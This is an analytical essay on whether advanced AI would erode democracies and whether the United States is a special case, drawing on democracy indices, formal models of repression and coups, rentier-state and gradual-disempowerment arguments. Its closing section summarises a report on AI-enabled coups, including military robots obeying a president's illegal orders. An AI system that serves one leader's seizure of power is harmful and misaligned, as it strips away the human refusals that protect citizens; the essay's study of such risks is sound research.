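# Would advanced AI erode democratic institutions, and is the United States a special case?

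## What it would mean for AI to erode a democracy

Political scientists, economists and AI researchers all ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would erode democratic institutions such as elections, courts, legislatures and civil services once machines can do much of the work for which governments now depend on people. Some researchers expect harm nearly everywhere. They think rulers share power because they need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and would have less reason to share it if they stopped needing them. Others expect AI to help governments that cannot collect taxes or pay teachers on time. In *AI and Democracy*, a survey of the field for the research programme Carnegie California, George and Klaus (2026) write that AI can spread disinformation and aid repression, but can also improve public services enough to "stave off backsliding".

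These views conflict less than they seem to, because a democratic government and a capable government are different things. The United States is one of the oldest democracies and home to the leading AI companies, so people who agree about AI and democracy in general can still disagree about the American case.

### Liberal democracy and two ways of losing it

In a liberal democracy, leaders win office in free and fair elections and govern within limits set by courts, a legislature and individual rights. The limits are the liberal part, as when a city obeys a judge's order to grant a permit it had refused for a protest against the mayor. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries on both the elections and the limits. Specialists on each country, typically five or more per question, judge matters such as media censorship and the impartiality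 of officials, and the project combines their answers into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1.

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, rights or checks on power, usually by an elected government. A governing party might put a loyalist in charge of the election commission one year, withdraw state advertising from critical newspapers the next, and then stop answering parliament's requests for documents. Each step looks like ordinary hardball politics. When a sitting leader removes the checks on his own power, the result is an executive takeover. Many political scientists, following Nancy Bermeo, call this process executive aggrandizement.

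Some democracies instead end outright in a coup, which is easy to date. A small group, often from inside the state, seizes power illegally, and elections usually stop. A commentary in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent worldwide fall in rule by elected officials largely to coups in countries including Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso and Niger.

Erosion is much harder to recognise when a country keeps its elections but elected officials lose control of decisions. Nord and colleagues use a definition of electoral democracy that requires elected officials to hold power "de facto", not only on paper. Suppose a welfare ministry adopts an AI system to decide who receives disability benefits. Parliament still passes the law and the minister still signs the regulations. But if the system's supplier can explain or alter how it treats a claim and nobody in the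 ministry can, a new majority may win an election and find that winning has changed little about who gets paid. This can happen without anyone breaking a law or cancelling a vote. Control over decisions can shift in the same way to a security agency or the president's own staff.

Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems. Informing a decision is very different from making it, and what matters is whether an accountable person could overrule the system and would know when to.

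The standard democracy ratings would probably register this kind of loss late. Nord and colleagues report that over the past decade, the average quality of elections barely changed in countries that still held them, while freedom of expression and organisation declined. Their measure of rule by elected officials fell when soldiers removed those officials. It would probably not change if a ministry deferred to its supplier's AI model, though ratings of legislative oversight might reflect some of the loss.

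Regime durability is how likely a form of government, democratic or not, is to survive from one year to the next. In practice, this means whether the next head of government will come to power by the same rules as the current one. A regime with a constant 2 percent risk of collapse each year has about a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty years. If some technology halves that risk, the chance rises to about 60 percent. AI could therefore make the world less democratic by keeping dictatorships in place for longer, even if no democracy fell.

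The fall of a dictatorship is not necessarily a gain for democracy. Democracy in Africa's *Problematizing the Democratic Imperative* cites political scientist Barbara Geddes's count of 85 authoritarian regimes that ended after 1974. Thirty were replaced by democracies that survived, and 34 by new authoritarian regimes. The rest became short-lived or unstable democracies, or collapsed into warlordism.

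### Why state capacity is a separate matter

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting taxes, enforcing law and delivering services. A government can tax imports if it controls a port, but to tax incomes it has to know who everyone is and what they earn, and it needs competent, honest officials. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, therefore count a high share of income tax in a country's revenue as a sign of administrative strength and a high share of trade tax as a sign of weakness. Total tax revenue is a rougher guide. It is about half of national income in France and Denmark and a few percent in some other countries, but part of that difference reflects what voters and politicians want rather than what the government is able to collect, according to Our World in Data's *State Capacity*.

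Hanson and Sigman divide state capacity into three parts: extracting revenue, keeping order by force, and administration. They leave out what the sociologist Michael Mann called despotic power, the range of things an elite can do without negotiating with organised groups in society, because it belongs to the type of regime. A government may be very good at carrying out orders whether or not anyone had to consent to them.

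Four countries show how much a country's scores on the two scales can differ. The capacity column below uses the Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration*, which compares civil services, for Denmark and Singapore. For South Sudan and the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, it uses an index of government effectiveness reported by the data site The Global Economy in *Vanuatu* and by the site History Said in *Denmark – Government Effectiveness 2023*.

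| Country | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | State capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.88 | Joint 3rd among civil services, 2024 |
| Singapore | 0.36 | 1st among civil services, 2024 |
| Vanuatu | 0.62 | −0.82 on government effectiveness, 2024 (world average 0.05) |
| South Sudan | 0.06 | Last of 203 on government effectiveness, 2023 |

Singapore has the top-ranked civil service but well under half of Denmark's democracy score. Vanuatu is far more democratic than Singapore, but its government works worse than the world average. The capacity figures come from two different indices, so the table cannot rank all four countries on a single scale. Both scales also rely on judgement. The World Bank builds its effectiveness index from perceptions in surveys and expert assessments, and warns that its governance scores are often too coarse to guide particular reforms. The differences in the table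 are large enough to hold despite this imprecision.

Countries also move between categories. *Democratization and De-Democratization* (Tilly 2012) placed India since independence among states with high capacity and a high level of democracy, closer to Canada than to Jamaica or Kazakhstan. Nord and colleagues now count India as an autocracy.

The same technology can strengthen a state and weaken its democracy. Software that matches bank transfers, property records and phone data to find undeclared income strengthens the tax office wherever it runs. If a judge has to approve each search, the effect may end there. If the president's staff can search the same database for people who give money to the opposition, the software also becomes a tool of digital repression, which means the use of surveillance, censorship, online disinformation or internet shutdowns to stop opposition. The economists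 Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the balance between state and society in which liberty survives. A state can leave the corridor by becoming too strong or too weak.

Hanson and Sigman found that states that taxed well also tended to police and administer well, which bears on whether governments could take the benefits of AI without the dangers. They gathered 21 indicators for up to 163 countries a year between 1960 and 2015, and modelled each indicator as its own linear function of a country's hidden level of capacity, plus noise. They tried versions with one, two and three hidden dimensions, and only the one-dimensional version converged consistently.

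If AI followed that pattern, a government that used it to improve its tax office would tend to get a stronger police force too. But the pattern comes from decades in which all three tasks drew on the same scarce supply of trained and reliable officials. Software might improve one without the others. A government could plausibly get cheap surveillance long before it gets an honest customs service, which would be worse than the historical pattern.

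### Transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that can do most economically important human work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In a hospital, for example, machines could handle the billing, the scheduling, the building repairs and most of the diagnosis. Nearly every other employer could do the same, including those that matter for politics, such as the tax office, the army and the police.

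In late 2026 the best AI systems work as agents, taking many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they have proved famous conjectures in mathematics. They are still well short of transformative AI. People do most paid work, including nearly all manual work, and there is no change yet in national productivity figures on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Researchers disagree widely about how long it will take to develop transformative AI.

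### Three claims

The dispute breaks down into three claims, which can be true or false independently of each other:

1. AI would erode democracies in general.
2. AI would help states with weak institutions.
3. The United States differs from other democracies in how AI would affect it.

The general claim about erosion rests on an old idea about where democratic rulers get their resources. The American Interest's *Grudging Consent* argues that undemocratic rulers tend to commandeer resources by threat, while democratic ones draw them from people with real power to refuse. AI that replaces those people would weaken that power. For the claim to hold "in general", democracies with quite different constitutions would have to move in the same direction, and AI would have to be the reason. The second condition is hard to meet because a decline was under way before capable AI existed. According to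 Nord and colleagues, the average country's democracy score peaked in 2012, and the population-weighted score peaked in 2003. Today's AI cannot have started that decline, but it could speed it up or make it harder to reverse.

Weak institutions are rules and agencies that do not reliably bind officials or get decisions carried out. AI may well help only with getting decisions carried out. For example, software can help investigators detect fraudulent invoices, but it does not prevent a minister from ordering them to stop. George and Klaus's hopeful argument also requires that AI improve services, that citizens notice and credit the government, and that the credit go to democratic institutions rather than to whoever is in power.

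People who call the United States a special case may mean either that it is safer than other democracies or that it is more at risk. Those who think it is safer point out that it is rich, that its constitution dates from the eighteenth century, and that power is divided among two chambers of Congress, independent courts and fifty states that run their own elections. Anyone trying to capture the whole system would have to win in many places.

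Others mean that the United States is more exposed. George and Klaus point out that American AI is largely private, unlike China's state-led model or Europe's mix of investment and regulation, and that this concentrates "immense power in a few Silicon Valley firms". The president is also powerful, commanding the armed forces and most of the agencies that would use AI. Hanson and Sigman cite Francis Fukuyama's judgement that the American state does relatively little but enforces its laws very effectively where it does act. Checks on the president have already weakened. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) describes a year of executive aggrandizement, and V-Dem cut the country's liberal democracy score from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025.

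Institutions that are hard to change can protect a democracy, but they can also keep it from adapting to AI. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A president therefore can't rewrite it alone, but it would also be hard to update if AI opened a gap that its authors could not have foreseen.

Whether the United States is a special case also depends on which countries it is compared with. It is richer and has a longer experience of democracy than the average democracy, but it differs little from Canada or Denmark in these respects. Its AI industry distinguishes it from all other democracies. The United States could therefore be safer than most democracies and still more exposed than its closest peers.

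### What the evidence can show

No democracy has yet experienced transformative AI, so every kind of evidence involves some extrapolation. Theory provides a mechanism, such as a ruler no longer needing taxpayers, and predictions that past cases can contradict. Scenarios help us examine whether a path from today to a seizure of power is coherent and which safeguards would have to fail along the way, but they provide little evidence of how likely that path is.

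Historians can study how the printing press, the factory and the telegraph affected governments over decades and see the complete outcomes. But there are few such cases, and none of those technologies could replace most human labour. Statistics that follow many regimes over many years allow wider comparison, but they leave causes uncertain. For example, a dictatorship that buys surveillance equipment may already have been more stable, or more fearful, than others. Expert ratings of democracies let researchers compare countries on aspects that no official statistic records, but the ratings reflect any blind spots the experts share.

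Experiments are much better at identifying causes. By randomly assigning some voters to talk with a chatbot, researchers can measure how the conversation changed their opinions. But these experiments measure persuasion over days or weeks, which is a small part of how a democracy could fail. Field trials in weak states can show whether a tool raised tax receipts or nurse attendance, but usually not how the government went on to use its new strength.

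Finally, only current cases let us observe decisions moving between officials, machines and companies, but it is easy to mistake evidence that AI is used for evidence of its effects. George and Klaus report a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees said they used an AI application daily or several times a week. In a 2025 survey of Californians, 4 percent said AI had significantly improved their access to public services, and 37 percent said they did not know.

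## The theory that democracy depends on rulers needing their people

Any forecast that AI will erode democracy in general depends on an explanation of why rulers share power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy, describe democracy as a concession that powerful people make when they cannot safely refuse. They divide a country into a small elite and a much larger group, the citizens. In the simplest case, the elite are the rich, and the citizens want to tax them. In other cases, the elite may be an army, a ruling party or, as in South Africa under apartheid, a racial minority.

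An elite facing an angry crowd could give it what it wants, such as cheaper bread, and keep the power to govern. A war, a bad harvest or a depression may let citizens threaten a revolution this year, but they can't count on being able to do it next year, when the elite could take everything back. This is what Acemoglu and Robinson call de facto power, which comes from what a group can do by force or disruption. De jure power, such as the vote, comes from the political system. An elite that extends the vote makes its concessions hard to reverse, because the citizens now set the taxes themselves.

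The British prime minister Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity of revolution." In Sweden, crowds stood around the chamber during the final vote on the reform of 1866, and a strike preceded the reform of 1909. But in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson also point out exceptions, including the United States, where white men won the vote with relatively little conflict, by the early 1820s in the northern and western states and by the late 1840s everywhere. Fear of revolution therefore explains American democracy less well than British or Swedish democracy, and the loss of that fear might matter less in the United States.

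### When repression costs less than sharing power

Acemoglu and Robinson turn the argument into a game with six quantities:

- δ is the elite's share of the population.
- θ is the elite's share of national income.
- τ is the tax rate that the majority would choose in a democracy. Everyone pays the same rate and receives an equal share of the proceeds.
- C(τ) is the income that taxation wastes, as a share of national income, because of administration, corruption and weaker incentives to work and invest.
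- μ is the share of national income that a revolution would destroy.
- κ is the share of everyone's income that repression would destroy.

The elite move first. They can repress the citizens, extend the vote, or keep power and promise to redistribute. If they don't repress, the citizens then decide whether to revolt. A revolution can be worthwhile only if

θ > μ

because it gives the citizens everything the elite had but destroys part of the total. If the destruction is larger than the elite's share, the citizens would end up with less than they have now.

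In a democracy, the majority raises the tax rate until the waste from a further increase cancels out the benefit. In symbols, C′(τ) = (θ − δ)/(1 − δ), where C′ is the extra waste from a slightly higher tax. The right side grows with θ, so a more unequal country votes for higher taxes. The elite compare what they would lose to those taxes with what they would lose by using force. They prefer repression to democracy if

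κ < [τ(θ − δ) + δC(τ)] / θ

The right side is the share of its income that the elite would lose, on balance, under democracy.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice can flip. Suppose the elite are 20 percent of the population and receive 60 percent of the income. If average income is 100, a member of the elite earns 300 and an ordinary citizen earns 50. Let the waste be C(τ) = τ²/2. The majority would choose a tax rate of 50 percent, and everyone would get 37.5 back. A citizen would end up with 62.5 and a member of the elite with 187.5, 37.5 percent less than before.

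Now suppose a revolution would destroy 55 percent of national income. The citizens would share what remained and get 56.25 each. They would prefer that to staying at 50, but would prefer democracy to either. The elite might keep power and promise the same taxes a democracy would set. If the citizens think there is only a one-in-five chance that the elite will keep the promise, it is worth 52.5 to them, less than they would get from a revolution, so they revolt.

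That leaves the elite with repression or democracy. If repression destroyed 45 percent of income, each member of the elite would keep 165. They would do better under democracy, so they would extend the vote. If automation cut that loss to 20 percent, each would keep 240, and they would choose repression.

Automation could make repression cheaper in two ways. Machines could do the work of police, informers and soldiers for less money. Repression also reduces income because prisoners and frightened or striking workers produce less, and this loss would shrink if machines did most of the work. The second effect is more distinctive because a ruler would benefit from it even without buying surveillance equipment.

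The outcome could also change even if the cost of repression did not fall. If automation raised the elite's share of income from 60 to 68 percent, the majority would vote for a 60 percent tax, and the elite would lose about 48 percent of their income under democracy. They would then lose less by repressing at the old cost of 45 percent. Automation might also remove the threat of revolution. If a revolution would destroy 65 percent of income instead of 55, citizens could not gain from one, and the elite would have no need to repress or share. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that a similar lack of pressure, which they attribute to low inequality, may explain why there is so little demand for political change in Singapore.

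In the model, AI making everyone richer would not make elites more willing to accept democracy. Every term in the inequality is a share, so multiplying all incomes by ten leaves their decision unchanged. This result assumes that an extra dollar is worth as much to a billionaire as to anyone else. Real elites may care less about losing a third of an enormous fortune than a third of a modest one, which is a decent reason for optimism about a very rich society, though a weaker one if elites want power.

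### When an elite would overturn a democracy

Democracies that already exist face a different decision, and it matters more for the United States. The elite no longer hold office, but they may at times be able to mount a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson write φ for the share of income that a coup would destroy, and assume that a successful coup ends redistribution. The elite then gain from a coup if

φ < [τ(θ − δ) + δC(τ)] / θ

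This is the repression threshold again. In both cases, the elite use force to escape the same taxes.

Voters can respond to the danger by lowering taxes, but they have the same commitment problem the elite had. The elite know that voters can raise taxes again once the danger passes. Let p be the chance that the lower rate lasts. If φ is below (1 − p) times the threshold, even a promise of no redistribution at all fails to prevent a coup.

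With the invented numbers above and p again at one in five, the elite would carry out a coup if it cost them less than 30 percent of their income and would leave democracy alone if it cost more than 37.5 percent. The table assumes that automation cuts the costs of repression and of a coup by the same amount.

| Invented example | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Income that force destroys (κ or φ) | 45% | 20% |
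| Elite income after using force | 165 | 240 |
| Elite income under democracy | 187.5 | 187.5 |
| What an elite in power does when citizens threaten revolt | Extends the vote | Represses |
| What an elite out of power does in a democracy | Accepts the taxes | Mounts a coup |

If a coup would cost between 30 and 37.5 percent, democracy survives only because voters ask for less. At 35 percent, they would have to cut the tax rate from 50 to about 35 percent to prevent a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson call such a democracy semiconsolidated. They cite research on El Salvador in the 1990s, where parties representing the majority tried to offer less redistribution because they feared a coup. If AI pushed a rich democracy into this range, elections would continue and no one would break a law. The change would be hard to see because voters often choose lower taxes for other reasons.

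The assumption that repression and coups get easier together is a strong one. A dictator who already owns a fleet of police drones can repress people more easily, but the fleet makes a coup easier only if the plotters can get control of it. Who could command automated forces and whether soldiers could still refuse are questions for the coup scenarios. Acemoglu and Robinson don't help much here, because they treat the army as a tool of one side or the other and leave a theory of the army's own interests to future work.

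They do explain why a democracy may outlast the conditions that produced it. Once people can vote, they form parties, unions and local clubs that would lose their value under a dictatorship, so their members have a reason to defend democracy. After the British reform of 1867, for example, the Conservatives and Liberals built national networks of organisers to reach the new voters. These organisations also make it easier to bring out a crowd, and the majority may gain more control over the army. All of this raises φ. Automation would weaken unions more than parties, because a union loses its main source of leverage when its members no longer do essential work, while a party can organise voters whether or not they have jobs.

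Norms could also matter. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that people may value democracy for its own sake, but argue that this doesn't change their conclusions unless it becomes the overriding motive. In the invented example, the attachment to democracy wouldn't have to be enormous to prevent a coup. If members of the elite would give up a fifth of their income to live in a democracy, the threshold would fall from 37.5 to 17.5 percent, and even the cheaper coup would no longer be worthwhile. The theory gives no way to know how large this attachment is, or whether it would last in people who had never needed their fellow citizens.

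In 2006, Acemoglu and Robinson were optimistic about the future of democracy. They expected education and new technology to make workers' skills more valuable, which would narrow the gap between elites and citizens and reduce conflict over taxes. If AI replaced skilled workers, technology's effect on the value of skills would become a reason for concern. Their other reasons for optimism, such as economic ties between countries and the end of Cold War support for dictators, don't depend on workers' skills. They also warned that weaker unions and left-wing parties might leave democracies stable but less responsive to the majority.

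### Five thousand years of mostly dictatorship

Some researchers reach a similar worry from the history of states. The first states appeared about five thousand years ago, and nearly all states since then have been dictatorships of some kind. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it. Democracy became common only in the last two hundred years, with a serious reversal partway through. Nobody living in the year 1000 had much reason to expect it.

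Two centuries is not long for a social trend. European witch-hunting grew rapidly in the early sixteenth century and had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth. But the spread of Christianity and Islam has lasted far longer, and states show no sign of disappearing. Without a count of how many two-century trends went on to last a thousand years, the record can only suggest that democracy's survival is uncertain. The states of the past five thousand years are also not a fair test of what an industrial economy can support, since almost all of them depended on farming.

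The argument therefore depends on why democracy spread when it did, and the proposed explanation builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's. In this account, industrialization gave elites less to fear from democracy. In a farming society, the elite's wealth is land, which a government can seize and divide without much affecting the harvest. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Owners also benefit from some of what voters want, such as schools that produce better workers. Meanwhile, refusing to share power became more dangerous because industrial workers lived close together in cities, strikes spread damage along supply chains, and governments needed mass armies.

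Full automation would undo most of these changes. Strikes and resistance to conscription would stop mattering if nobody needed the workers or the conscripts, and machines might put down protests. Public schools would no longer make the owners of industry richer. Most people might live on welfare payments, and the rich would obviously owe little of their wealth to their own work, so voters might demand much more redistribution. Taxing the owners might also do less damage to production.

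The usual reply is that democracy may emerge and survive for different reasons. Getting an authoritarian elite to accept elections for the first time is a special problem that an established democracy no longer has. Its people's norms and identities have changed, as has the role of its army, and political scientists who study backsliding generally find consolidated democracies fairly resilient. Pessimists answer that institutions tend to persist, but probably not for centuries after the conditions that allowed them to emerge have gone. They think the causes of democracy's emergence and survival overlap heavily, though not completely.

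Both sides may be right about different periods. An argument about centuries gives little reason to expect democracy to collapse within twenty years of automation, and even a few decades of inertia could give voters enough time to protect themselves. The pessimists' case is much stronger if nothing replaces the lost bargaining power during that time.

### Would the advantages of democracy survive automation?

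In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) asked whether six explanations of democracy's success would each still hold after large-scale automation. Three of them explain democracy's rise and three explain its survival. He based his answers on a review of existing research and on forecasts, not on new data.

His first explanation for the rise of democracy is that economic development reduced inequality. When the gap between rich and poor narrows, voters have less reason to demand high taxes, and owners who can move their capital abroad have less reason to fear them. He expects AI to increase growth but sees no conclusive evidence about its effect on inequality. Oil states show that growth doesn't bring democracy if the wealth is hard to move, and it is unclear whether AI wealth will be. Data centres stay where they are, but a company can quickly move profits and copy models across borders.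 If AI wealth is mobile, its owners may tolerate democracy because voters can't tax them much, but voters would then get little of that wealth.

The second explanation is security. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt drove democratisation, because countries where citizens own many guns are not noticeably more democratic. This is a weak test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which the danger comes from strikes, riots and crowds rather than privately owned guns. He gives more weight to foreign wars. Governments needed large armies and the taxes to pay for them, and offered the vote in return. Historians and economists have also tested this claim statistically. Drones would reduce the need for soldiers. But if small groups could also get autonomous weapons, governments might again have reason to keep their citizens content, though the public would be much less safe.

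The third explanation is that industry needed educated workers. But von Knebel himself points out that schooling took decades to pay off and the gains went to the whole economy, so an individual factory owner had little reason to support it. Since this motive was never very strong, automation can't weaken it much. AI companies still compete fiercely for talent, but they need a small number of highly trained people, not an educated population.

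On survival, he first considers economic performance, citing research by Acemoglu and colleagues that found democratisation raises income per person by about 20 percent. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, but others found no link. Von Knebel sees no good reason to expect democracies to keep any advantage once AI systems do most of the inventing. That is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the advantage would disappear.

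Democracies have also tended to win their wars. Automation could remove any benefit they get from more motivated soldiers, and autocracies might use controversial weapons with fewer scruples. However, democracies seem to win partly because they choose their wars more carefully, since political opponents can object in public and a leader who loses may be voted out. Automation would not change this directly, although voters might worry less about a war with few casualties.

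Von Knebel thinks the last advantage, better use of information, is the most likely to vanish. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy, and AI might let a central government do so. That conclusion seems hasty. Planning also failed because managers misreported what they had produced, and more computing power would not make frightened managers report honestly. AI would help much more if sensors and automatic records replaced their reports.

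He finds cause for concern under all six headings, but his method made this likely. He emphasised factors that automation would probably affect and largely left out others, such as democratic neighbours and past experience of political pluralism, which may keep supporting democracy however much work is automated. He also acknowledges that modern democracy is too young to provide much data. His argument is most convincing about workers and soldiers, because governments demonstrably needed them and automation removes that need.

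### A government that lives on AI income

A rentier state gets most of its income from resources such as oil, so it depends little on taxing its people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this idea to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that when AI produces most of the income, governments and companies will lose their reason to invest in people, as the rulers of some oil states have. This adds to Acemoglu and Robinson's model because it requires no threats or repression. Rulers might just stop maintaining the schools and hospitals that once made their taxpayers more productive.

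A formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood shows how far the tax base could move. According to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national income, is

(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable base responds to taxation. Take an invented ε of 0.5. If workers receive 60 percent of national income, the ceiling is about 46 percent. If they receive 20 percent, it falls to about 18 percent, however determined the tax office is. A government that wanted to spend more than that would have to find the money elsewhere, most likely from AI companies or their customers.

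Saudi Arabia and Oman provide their citizens with extensive public services. Irwin and colleagues therefore describe them poorly when they write that most people there, as in Venezuela, live in abject poverty because their states don't need them. Von Knebel's comparison is more plausible. He suggests that elites might buy support with basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all. Citizens of an AI-funded state might live comfortably but have no way to object to what the government chose to give them. Statistical studies of whether oil causes autocracy limit how much we can infer from the comparison with oil states.

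AI income also differs from oil income in who collects it. Oil states usually own their oil, but private companies own the AI in the United States, so the government would depend on a few large taxpayers that could bargain with it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which AI companies control a large part of the world's mental work and can punish a country by cutting off its access, much as a union calls a strike. Elites in this scenario would also have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

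Kulveit and colleagues describe a less deliberate process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They point out that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to run. A government needs clerks, who may object to a cruel rule, and a company needs customers and staff. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, each replacement may make sense by itself, yet institutions can drift away from what people want without anyone seizing them. The changes can also reinforce each other, for instance when companies that profit from automation spend the money lobbying against limits on it.

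Suppose a welfare ministry replaces most of its caseworkers with software that is cheaper and makes fewer errors. Nobody intends to weaken democracy. But the caseworkers also noticed when a rule produced absurd results, told a journalist or a member of parliament, and sometimes quietly declined to apply it. The software may do none of this unless somebody designs it to.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't represent gradual disempowerment, because it assumes an elite that knows what it wants and acts on it. The lack of such an elite also makes gradual disempowerment harder to test. Evidence of elites plotting against elections would support the model, but a lack of such evidence wouldn't show whether drift was happening. Researchers would have to look for changes in what governments do when citizens object, and compare offices that have automated with similar ones that haven't.

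### What labour's share of income shows

If rulers are starting to need their people less, workers' share of national income should be falling. In the United States, employee pay and benefits fell below half of gross domestic income in 2026.

The fall in employees' share of the country's income fits the theory, but it is far smaller than the theory requires. Employees still receive about half of that income, not counting what the self-employed earn, and governments can still raise a great deal by taxing wages. The share can also fall because profits rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weak competition between companies. Without a matching jump in productivity, it is too early to treat this fall as the start of a post-labour economy.

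Labour's share is also only a rough guide to the quantities in the theory. It counts a chief executive's salary as labour income and the dividends in a nurse's pension fund as capital income, so it doesn't directly measure the elite's share, θ. It is an even worse measure of leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson write that a strike led by managers at Venezuela's state oil company in December 2002 crippled the economy for two months. The managers didn't control the presidency or the constitution, and their wages were surely a small part of national income. They had power because their strike stopped the oil.

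The people who run power stations and data centres might acquire the same kind of power in a heavily automated economy. Automation would then concentrate leverage among fewer workers before removing it, and labour's share of income could fall a long way while a few thousand technicians could still bring the country to a halt. That would do little for everyone else unless the technicians took their side. A better test of the theory would measure how much output a country loses when different groups refuse to work, and whether this loss is shrinking.

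### Can voters keep power without wages?

The vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Retired people earn no wages and can't strike, but politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them because they vote. But pensioners live in a country where election results are enforced by police officers, judges and soldiers, most of whom expect to draw a pension themselves and have parents who already do. Nobody has yet seen whether the vote would still protect people if almost no one's labour were needed and machines did the enforcing.

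This suggests that wages matter less than whether the people or systems that carry out the government's orders would obey an election result. Losing reliable control over the courts, the tax office and the police would be worse for voters than losing their jobs, which might reduce their power very little if they kept that control.

Citizens could use their vote, while they still have it, to secure a share of AI income. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives them a good reason to act soon. It holds that people demand institutions because they expect their power to fade, as that of today's workers may be about to. Irwin and colleagues similarly argue that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose their incentive to do so.

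They prefer a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and produces. AI companies already bill customers by the token. With a 10 percent tax, a company that charged $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud company running the model would check the token count, first with outside tests, then with a standard estimate for that type of model, and finally by inspecting the system. The tax would go to the country where customers use the AI, so countries without an AI industry could collect it too.

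Other proposals are harder to enforce or easier to avoid. A levy on companies that lay off workers after automating requires an official to decide why each worker left. Raising the corporate tax is simple to audit, but international companies can shift profits to low-tax countries. Irwin and colleagues also consider objections to their own plan, including that it could discourage innovation and that countries with leading AI companies might block it.

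Another problem is that, to avoid distorting investment, their version would tax only final consumers, not businesses that buy AI to make something else. A company that replaced its accountants with AI agents would therefore seem to pay no tax on the agents' work, although this is the kind of replacement that makes the tax necessary. The government could recover the money through a general tax on what the company sells, which is close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend while people are still the main consumers.

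Even a perfect token tax would solve only the budget problem. The government would still depend on AI income and citizens would receive payments from it, the arrangement that makes rentier states unresponsive. Citizens would be in a stronger position if they owned part of the AI industry directly, for example through shares held in each person's own name that paid dividends without an annual government decision. To take the shares away, the government would have to openly seize property from most of the population.

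A government that no longer feared its citizens could still take away their payments or their share of ownership. Carvalho is right that elites would have little material reason to support such payments once they stopped needing workers, and property rights depend on courts and officials to enforce them. Voters would need to secure shared ownership early, while they could still punish a party that opposed it, and keep control of the institutions that protect it.

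## Scenario analyses: seizures of power, all-seeing states and overwhelmed states

Anyone who wants to overthrow a democracy today has to persuade, frighten or deceive many of the people who enforce its election results. Several researchers have written scenarios in which AI removes that need, so a small group could seize power. Others describe slower changes that require no plot. A government might become able to detect and punish every breach of the law, or it might lose its authority to private groups with powerful AI of their own.

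### Why coups need so many people

Acemoglu and Robinson leave out the army's own interests. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asked what officers do once a coup has begun. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data about 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, roughly half of which failed.

Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to choose. Officers on the losing side may face prison or execution. Officers also fear starting a civil war. In a 2022 podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, he gave the example of Spain, where a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed led to a long and bloody war. He said some officers back the side they expect to win even though they would prefer the other.

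An invented example shows how much depends on expectations. Suppose ten commanders control the forces around a capital, and a coup will succeed if six of them join. A commander who joins a successful coup gains 1 point, and one who joins a failed coup loses 5. Staying loyal costs 4 points if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. If q is the commander's estimate of the chance of success, joining is the better choice when

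q − 5(1 − q) > −4q

which is true whenever q is above 50 percent. If all ten commanders put the chance at 20 percent, nobody joins and the coup fails. If they all put it at 80 percent, everyone joins and it succeeds. The government could be equally popular in both cases. Principles help, but only up to a point. If joining troubled a commander's conscience enough to cost another 3 points, he would still join once he put the chance of success above 80 percent.

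Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact", which means bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. This is why plotters have so often tried to seize the radio station. A small part of the army can win if the rest wait to see what happens.

In an old democracy, almost every officer expects the others to refuse, so a plotter starts with q close to zero. Singh told Democracy Paradox that successful coups are rare in established democracies and in well-organised autocracies. They are most common in countries between the two, especially poor ones and those that have had coups before. He doesn't know why. Established democracies may be safe because soldiers consider the government legitimate, or because capable agencies discover plots early. The reason matters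 for AI because replacing soldiers with machines would remove the protection that comes from soldiers' loyalty, but AI might make the agencies better at discovering plots.

### How AI could replace the people a plotter needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, examines this danger. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking, along with robots that can do a soldier's job. These capabilities are far beyond today's systems, but in 2025 many researchers and company leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

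The simplest danger is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A president who commands the armed forces might insist that new military robots obey him, as soldiers do. The designers might tell the robots to follow both the law and the president without deciding which comes first. If the president then gave an illegal order, the robots could carry it out without any soldiers, who might have refused.

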